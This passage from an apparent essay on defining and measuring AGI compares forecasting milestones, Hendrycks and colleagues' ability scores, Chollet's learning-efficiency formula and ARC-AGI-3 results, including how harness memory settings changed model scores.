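### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasters also need definitions they can apply. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work "at or above human level" across many domains. They chose this definition because it emphasises measurable task performance. It closely resembles OpenAI's, but a system that only matches human workers can meet it.

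Forecast dates can vary greatly with how a milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption for both milestones. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years is hard to justify, and the wording of the questions probably caused much of it. We can therefore learn little from differences of a few years between forecasts of different milestones.

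Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and the site later scores them, spells out its criteria in more detail. It asks when developers will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which must be a single, unified program that can:

- "reliably pass a Turing test" of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
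- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- "learn the classic Atari game" Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

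The fourth condition is the clearest test of learning in any of these milestones, because it limits how much the system can practice. The limit on SAT exams has a similar purpose. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 75th percentile, but outsiders could not count the exams in its training data. Metaculus also notes that a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four conditions, so this milestone doesn't set the bar above human ability, which was Sutskever's complaint.

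Metaculus's question on the "first general AI system" sets four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose it and may send pictures and sound. It must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, given suitable robotic parts and written instructions. On a benchmark of 57 subjects, including professional law and medicine, it must get at least 75 per cent in every subject and 90 per cent on average. It must also solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on its first attempt. A surgeon would fail on law, programming or both. None of the four conditions limits how much training the system may have had, so this is purely a performance definition.

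On 26 July 2026 the median Metaculus forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters on these questions once expected such systems in about fifty years, but by 2025 expected them in about five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected it in 2047. The expert figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050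 (0.8 × 0.5), although medians from different questions do not combine exactly. Like the 2025 Microsoft agreement, the institute's milestone depends on a panel's judgment.

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses milestones that matter for how fast AI might improve itself. Its "automated coder" can do all the coding at a company developing AGI. Its "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones are defined by performance. The forecasts rely partly on how quickly the length of programming tasks AI can complete is growing. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

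### A system that learns any office job in six months

Suppose the Pupil can learn any office job in six months but knows none on release. Six months is reasonable for people too, since Patel guessed that a new employee at SSI is probably "net productive" by then. Like Sutskever's fifteen-year-old, the Pupil starts with good general schooling. After six months in a job, it is as good as a competent employee. After three years, copies of it work in most offices, and the extra practice has made it better than the average employee but not better than the top tenth. It never learns manual work.

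| Milestone | Day one | After six months | After three years of wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, counting all paid work | No | No | Probably not, if most pay is for other work |
| OpenAI's Charter, counting only office work | No | No, it equals people but does not outperform them | Yes |
| Sarma and colleagues, counting only office work | No | Yes, if copies count together | Yes |
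| Metaculus: weakly general AI | Probably, after some practice at the game | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | No | No | No, it cannot build the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | No | No |
| Automated coder | No | Probably | Yes |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | No | No |

The condition about copies matters because one copy learning 500 office jobs in turn, at six months per job, would need 250 years. If 500 copies each learned one job, they could all be ready in six months. The Charter's word "systems" easily covers this case, but the contract's wording is "a system", and lawyers might argue about whether 500 copies with different experience are still one system.

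Under OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft, the Pupil would be pre-AGI technology on the day of release, so Microsoft's licence would cover it. Copies might then learn their jobs at Microsoft's own customers until they together outperformed people at most work. At that point OpenAI's board could declare AGI and exclude the system from the licence, so Microsoft would lose its existing rights as a result of what the copies had learned. The October 2025 terms would have avoided this dispute because the licence also covered post-AGI models.

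The revenue payments would still have depended on the date AGI was verified. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, each six months of delay would cost OpenAI $5 billion. OpenAI would have reason to argue that the ability to learn any office job was enough, and Microsoft would have reason to answer that the definition refers to outperforming people. Microsoft would be right about the wording. Under the April 2026 terms, the Pupil's progress would not affect the payments, so the argument would be pointless.

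Metaculus would probably resolve its weakly general question within weeks of the Pupil's release, recording the date and scoring the forecasts. The general question would stay open as long as no AI system could assemble the car, even if the Pupil were in most offices. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the economic upheaval could still get a poor score on that question.

Suppose one forecaster predicted in 2026 that a system able to learn any office job would arrive in January 2033, and another gave the same date for systems that outperform people at most office work. If the Pupil came out that month, the first forecast would be right and the second would be up to three years too early, even though the forecasters might have agreed completely about the technology. This is why Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years should not be averaged with forecasts of the Charter's milestone. A forecast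 based on a trend in programming ability could even move later at first, because the Pupil would score badly on programming tasks when released.

### Whether to define AGI by finished work

The main argument for performance definitions is that people can check them. They can ask a system to prepare a set of accounts and compare the result with an accountant's. To check a claim that a system could learn accountancy, somebody has to teach it, and if it fails, the developer can blame the teaching. Performance definitions are also closer to what most governments and firms need to know, because a system that could learn a job but had not yet done so would not have replaced any workers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reassess their plans when they see concrete signs, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

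The history of the Microsoft clause weakens the claim that these definitions are easy to check. Two rich companies with strong reasons to be precise began with the Charter's phrase, added a profit figure and then a panel, and finally stopped making anything depend on the definition. No definition in this section is both easy to check and closely tied to economic effect. Metaculus's conditions are precise, but a system could meet them without being useful at work, or completely change office work and still fail them because it couldn't build a model car. The Charter's definition and the Forecasting Research Institute's are much closer to economic effect, but a panel or board has to apply them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that leading benchmarks often stop separating the best systems within two years of release. After Astra's release, the researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer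 Society, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

The objection to performance definitions is that a capable learner meets them late. On its first day, the Pupil would show neither of the signs that Sarma and colleagues suggest, although it might be the most important system ever released. Six months later it could be doing work in hundreds of occupations. A government that waited for evidence of finished work would have no warning while the Pupil was learning, and would then have to deal with all those occupations at once. But if developers add skills one at a time, as with the Expert, performance measures rise gradually and governments have plenty of notice.

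How much this matters depends on how fast the system learns and what the definition is for. A six-month delay hardly matters in a forecast with a fifteen-year range. It matters more for a contract that involves large payments, or for a government that needs a year to prepare its unemployment offices. If the Pupil took ten years to learn each job, performance measures would give enough warning for most purposes.

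Testing directly whether a system can learn jobs would help, though it also takes time. Confirming that a system can learn an office job in six months takes six months, unless shorter tasks turn out to be a good guide to longer ones. But testers could teach it twenty jobs chosen at random instead of checking every job, and they could do so before the developer sold any copies. If it learned all twenty, there might still be a few jobs it couldn't learn, but probably not many. If a tenth of all jobs were beyond it, the chance of it learning all twenty would be only about 12 per cent (0.9^20).

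Forecasters could also keep a performance definition and estimate how likely a system is to meet it soon. OpenAI used this approach when it promised to help a rival with a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. Such a trigger can apply to the Pupil on its first day and still refer to work that people can eventually check. But it depends on an estimate of how fast the system will learn, and a developer with money at stake could bias that estimate in either direction.

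## Scoring AI against an educated adult: "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It compares AI systems with a single person, whereas OpenAI's Charter compares them with the workforce. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern neural networks; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities that the paper uses.

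"A Definition of AGI" defines human-level AI, not what its authors call "economy-level" AI. They leave out physical skills and the know-how of particular jobs, and they don't claim that their score predicts automation. They also reject the reported $100 billion profit test, because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Since no educated adult knows every trade, this definition avoids much, but not all, of Sutskever's complaint that AGI demands more than any person can do. The authors admit that a score of 100 per cent takes more than a college degree, since it describes somebody who has mastered every area they test.

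### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, after three psychologists. For about a century, researchers have given people large collections of tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who remember long lists of digits usually remember long lists of words too, so the two tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

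Hendrycks and colleagues used the theory to define ten abilities worth 10 points each, and scored two OpenAI models on them, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Anything from a missing letter to proofreading a long document | 6 | 10 |
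| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new things days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
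| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and short videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks as fast as an educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

"A Definition of AGI" lists tasks with pass marks rather than supplying a ready-made exam, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. For science, a system needs the top mark in two of physics, chemistry and biology on the AP exams, which American pupils take for college credit. The third subject earns nothing extra. In algebra, a system gets one point for SAT-level problems and another for competition problems. For induction, the paper uses two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern. A system that does worse than the median person gets nothing, and full marks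 require the 90th percentile.

These pass marks make progress look more sudden than it probably was. GPT-4's zero for reasoning doesn't mean it couldn't reason at all. In deduction, for example, the pass mark is 86 per cent on a set of logic questions, and a system that gets 80 per cent may score the same as one that guesses.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Long-term memory storage is the ability closest to a learner definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the capability to continually learn new information. Testers must start a new session before asking any questions, and must turn off external tools such as internet search. The 10 points have three parts:

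- Four points are for linking things together, such as matching names to faces after 48 hours' worth of other experience, or applying a data-cleaning procedure that somebody taught the system a week earlier.
- Three points are for remembering the gist of a story, a film or last week's conversations.
- Three points are for exact recall of things like a phone number, a limerick or a diagram.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part, as one would expect of models whose weights stay fixed after release. The authors call this condition "amnesia" and think it is perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

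"A Definition of AGI" also argues that other strengths can hide this weakness. A model with a long context window, which lets it take in a lot of text at once, can read a company's entire codebase before each task and seem to know the project. But this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Web search makes up for the model's unreliable recall of facts in its weights and hides its lack of any memory of its own experience. A model helping with a firm's books can look up the Swedish VAT rate, but it can't search the web to find out that a supplier sent the same invoice twice last spring. The paper suggests adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

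The argument is convincing about search but less clear about notes. "A Definition of AGI" doesn't say whether a notes file kept by the harness counts as an external tool. If it doesn't count, several of the storage tests become fairly easy, since a note can hold a phone number, an email sign-off or the steps of a procedure. A developer could then raise the score by several points without changing the model's weights.

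In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scores for newer models would have been useful the following month, when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived and Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, criticizes Marcus for then arguing from ten other requirements, which he had set out in a bet, instead of the definition he had helped write.

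### Scoring a fifteen-year-old

Sutskever's fifteen-year-old learns very well but knows little. The scores below are rough estimates based on the paper's pass marks, not test results. The second column is for an imagined leading model of late 2026 that keeps GPT-5's strengths and is better at reasoning, images and sound, but has no notes file.

| Ability | Fifteen-year-old | Model of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
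| General knowledge | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 7 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | 9 |
| Working memory | 9 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 7 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 7 |
| Speed | 8 | 4 |
| **Total** | **78** | **66** |

The fifteen-year-old has common sense and knows plenty of songs and films, but would not get top marks in two AP sciences. They can do arithmetic and school-level maths problems but not calculus. They get full marks for not inventing facts, because the test penalises wrong answers and a sensible teenager who doesn't know something can say so. They lose three points for visual processing because people can't produce realistic images and videos unaided, so most educated adults would lose those points too.

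The fifteen-year-old learner beats the model on this performance definition despite knowing so little, because the paper gives only 30 points to knowledge, reading and writing, and maths, and most of the rest to basic faculties that a bright teenager already has. Of the 22 points the learner is missing, 14 are in those three school subjects, and it could earn them by studying. The model's largest gap is in storage, which it can't close by studying because it would forget what it studied. If the testers allowed notes, the model might get six of the ten storage points and reach 72.

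Whether the fifteen-year-old or the model ranks higher depends on the weights. If we group the three school subjects as knowledge, treat storage as learning, and put the other six abilities together, the fifteen-year-old gets 53 per cent of the available points for knowledge, 100 per cent for learning and 87 per cent for the rest. The model gets 100, 0 and 60 per cent.

| Weights (knowledge / learning / rest) | Fifteen-year-old | Model without notes | Model with notes |
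|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 10 / 60 (the paper's) | 78 | 66 | 72 |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| 10 / 50 / 40 | 90 | 34 | 64 |

If the weight on learning stays at 10 per cent, the model without notes outscores the fifteen-year-old once the weight on knowledge exceeds about 46 per cent. Someone choosing an assistant for next week might reasonably prefer the weights in the second row, while someone hiring for ten years might prefer those in the third.

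Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to avoid guessing which matter most. They point out that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's scores on other mental tests, but that this may not hold for AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights affect how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not whether it counts as AGI, because reaching 100 requires full marks on every ability.

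### Google DeepMind's grid and its ten faculties

Google DeepMind had taken a different approach in 2023 with *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues. The paper rates systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". Systems are either narrow or general, and a general one must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

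The grid already included learning as part of what makes a system general. This idea goes back to Goertzel's book, whose definition of AGI required systems to learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. But Morris and colleagues did not provide a set of tests, and it isn't obvious where the Pupil would go on their grid, because on its first day it would be excellent at learning new skills and poor at nearly every other task that requires training.

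*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from the same company, also coauthored by Legg, divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing one's own mind) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

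Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties. A system that keeps using euros after a bookkeeper tells it that a supplier bills in kronor has failed to learn, while one that gets the currency right on Monday and wrong on Friday has failed to remember. Both would score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tests. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of learning, including learning from watching others, from practice and from rewards, and say that a truly adaptable system should keep what it learns.

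They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile gives the share of people a system beats on each faculty, with no overall score. They say earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. This criticism seems partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues base some pass marks on measured human performance, but others are round numbers, such as 80 per cent on a set of chart questions.

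The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the whole system. A notes file would then count, provided that the people in the sample could keep notebooks. This suits a learner definition, since an employer wants a recruit to know the currency, whether from memory or from a sticky note. They admit that if a system is allowed to search the web during a history test, the test shows only that it can search the web.

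The framework is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build private tests. Until those tests exist, nobody can use the framework to compare a system's ability to learn with a high-school graduate's.

### Whether learning is one ability among ten

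Both frameworks list learning as one ability among others. Anyone who agrees with Sutskever will object that most of the others come from learning, as algebra does. The fifteen-year-old would pick up the missing 14 points over a few years, while the model would stay at 66 until its developer trained a new version. A point for storage therefore seems worth more than a point for history, and a sum that weights them equally will underrate good learners.

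Hendrycks and colleagues have partly conceded this. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They could reply that the objection is true of people but not of today's AI. GPT-5 got full marks in maths and none for storage because it learned its maths before release, by a process that the storage tests don't measure. This is a good reply for the existing scores, but it is less helpful for predicting how a system will do in a job its developer never trained it for, where it can improve only by learning after release.

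Another problem with using storage to represent learning is that most of the tests check whether a system remembers things, not whether it gets better at anything. Learning a named procedure is worth one point, and so is adapting to a card-sorting game whose hidden rule keeps changing, a task the authors relate to the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A system with perfect recall could get all ten points for storage and still be bad at bookkeeping after six months of practice.

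Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores, because an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He replaces it with a family of averages, ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p), where each s is the score on one ability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder, and at −1 a single score near zero brings the result close to zero. Fourati takes the mean of the results for every p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 from 58 (he starts one point above the published total) to 24. By the same method, the fifteen-year-old would drop only from 78 to about 75, because none of the scores is very low.

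Fourati thinks his figure is more realistic because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. That is weak support, since any formula that produced a low number would also have matched it. His results also depend on how he handles scores of zero, which break the formula. He replaces them with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16 at p = 0. Replacing the zero with one per cent would give it about 39.

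The stricter average also drops sharply for a zero in any ability, not only memory. A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90 under Hendrycks and colleagues' average but only about 38 under Fourati's, although deafness doesn't stop anyone from learning a profession. So the formula makes the missing memory more visible but treats it like any other missing ability.

Testers could recognise a capable learner by scoring a system, giving it a month of lessons and scoring it again. A fifteen-year-old would gain points, but a model with fixed weights would not unless its notes from the lessons helped. The lessons would have to cover subjects the system didn't already know, because a model with full marks in maths couldn't score any higher there.

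## Measuring the speed of learning: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

A before-and-after test works only if the testers know what the system had learned before the lessons began. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) based his definition of intelligence on this point. He complained that AI researchers still measured progress by skill at particular games, from chess to Dota 2, and argued that a developer who knows the game in advance can give a system almost any level of skill without making it any better at learning.

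### How developers buy skill

A developer can write the knowledge into the program by hand, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue. Chollet thinks the intelligence then belongs to the engineers, and that the finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

A developer can also make a program more skilled by giving it more data. Chollet's example is a program with a table of recorded situations and a good response to each. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies the response. With unlimited recordings it could master any video game, but it would never cope with anything very different from the recordings. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it,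 players who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that beat it reliably.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because they have to learn it. Someone who plays chess well can probably learn other things too. An employer who sees an applicant's perfect score in a bookkeeping exam can therefore expect the applicant to cope with next year's tax rules. A language model may get the same score only because its training data contained thousands of similar exams.

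### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks. He measures what a system knows and learns by the length of computer programs. For any task, there is some shortest program that does it well, and a system has to acquire whatever part of that program it lacks. Apart from skill itself, the formula has three main ingredients:

- Priors are the share of the shortest good program that the system already has before it practises.
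- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in practice, counted only while it is still new to the system. Extra repetition therefore costs a fast learner nothing, but it counts against a slow learner that still needs it.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest good program that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that did perfectly in practice. It is zero if the real task is just like the practice.

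In simplified form, a system's intelligence on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in the range, weights each task by how much we value it, and allows for practice going well or badly.

Suppose the shortest program for keeping a firm's books well is 1,000 bits long (a real one would be far longer). Two recruits start with 400 of those bits from ordinary schooling. The quick one needs 600 bits of information from practice, while the slow one needs to hear things several times and uses 1,200. Their practice covers ordinary months but not the annual accounts, so they have to work out 300 bits themselves. The Expert, the imaginary system that can do 900 jobs on release but never learns another, starts with the whole program.

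| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result at full skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recruit | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow recruit | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| The Expert | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Expert scores zero for bookkeeping, and would score zero for each of its other jobs, because nothing about them is new to it. The Pupil starts out unable to do any of the jobs but can learn them all, and it gets a positive score for each one it learns. No performance definition would rank the Pupil above the Expert on the day of release.

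Nobody can calculate such scores for real systems, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program that does a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for people who design tests, and doesn't claim it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it. That seems enough for a learner definition of AGI, which only needs to identify good learners.

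Chollet's definition still requires a choice of tasks, and he chooses ones that matter to people because he thinks human intelligence is broad but far from universal, much as a very fit person can climb Everest but can't live on Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues' "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is also measured by the speed of adapting, but they don't want to limit it to human tasks.

### From puzzles to games

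Chollet published a set of puzzles with the 2019 paper. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that psychologists think people are more or less born with, such as that objects persist when they move or that some things are inside others. An average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Language models did poorly on them until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to work through problems step by step before answering. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

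The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark consists of 135 small games that no player has seen before. Each has several levels, shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press at most five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter.

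The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also used a test in the spirit of Chollet's formula to check that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

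### The human baseline and the score

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

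For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took. The baseline is the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two if an even number finished. People who gave up don't count, which makes the baseline stricter on hard levels, where only the better players finish.

An action is a key press or a click, and thinking between actions does not count. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar game, because each action gives the player one more observation, and observations are roughly what Chollet means by experience.

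The score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the AI's number, squared. Later levels weigh more. The paper works its examples with five levels, although it also requires every game to have at least six. Here is an invented game with five:

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
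| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | | **3.78** |

The AI's score for the game is 3.78 ÷ 15, or about 25 per cent, even though it finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring it would be about 37 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio so that a system can't get a good score through random trial and error. To save money, it also stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level the AI finishes scores at least about 4 per cent.

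An AI that beats the baseline can score more than 100 per cent on a level. The paper puts the limit at 115 per cent, though its equation would allow about 132 per cent. The extra credit can make up for slightly low scores on the game's other levels, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, which is 10 ÷ 15 in the example. The overall score is the average over all games.

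### Results from March to September 2026

The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The first version of the paper used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline, which was harder to match than the revised one.

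These are the main scores on the 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Figures for the models between March and July come from Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
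| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September), foundation's standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September), OpenAI's own way of managing memory | 99.9% |

The very low scores in March may partly reflect trouble with images and space rather than with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate benchmark of games with hidden rules, includes five new games that copy the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. In the text versions, people lost their advantage over the models in the number of steps needed. The foundation thinks perception was not the obstacle, because models solved some of the original games once researchers gave them a good strategy. Five games are too few to settle this, and the text versions could differ from the originals in other ways.

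Astra's result is strong even if the early scores were misleading. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that this was effectively "human parity on the benchmark". If anything, that understates the result. Alberto wrote in July that people reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI has estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier.

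However, Astra was much more expensive than a person. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula and the benchmark's score both leave out the cost of computing, so "as efficient as a human" here means only that the model needed as little experience of the game as a person did.

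### Whether the model or the harness did the learning

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from what the software around the model lets it remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's best model. The model reasons privately before each move, and the foundation's harness discarded that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not why it had made them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

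The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. If each grid cell takes one character, a picture of the game takes 4,096, so the record can hold about 42 pictures, while some levels take a person 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and when the record grew too long, it summarised the earlier part instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

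Chollet accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any paying customer. The foundation now publishes a score for each of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep during a game. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's private reasoning carries over and the developer's own compaction handles long games.

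| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, made between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, since Sol got its score in the Standard harness.

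The headline goes too far, though. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games, not even what the keys do, and it can't suggest a move, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. The harness determined how much of what the model learned was kept for the next move. OpenAI's July test also kept Sol's reasoning and compacted its history, but Sol still scored only 38.3 per cent on easier games.

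The people who write a harness can do the learning for the model. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. That result would be expected if the researchers had supplied a strategy that fitted some games and not others, and this is why the foundation keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

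The two Astra scores also suggest that good notes can only partly replace memory. Under the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the next steps of its plan. It scored 62.7 per cent this way, so a model can teach itself a fair amount through notes. But with its reasoning preserved, the same model at the same setting scored 98.6 per cent, so the notes must have left out something useful. A person playing from their own notes, with no memory of why they had written them, would probably do worse too.

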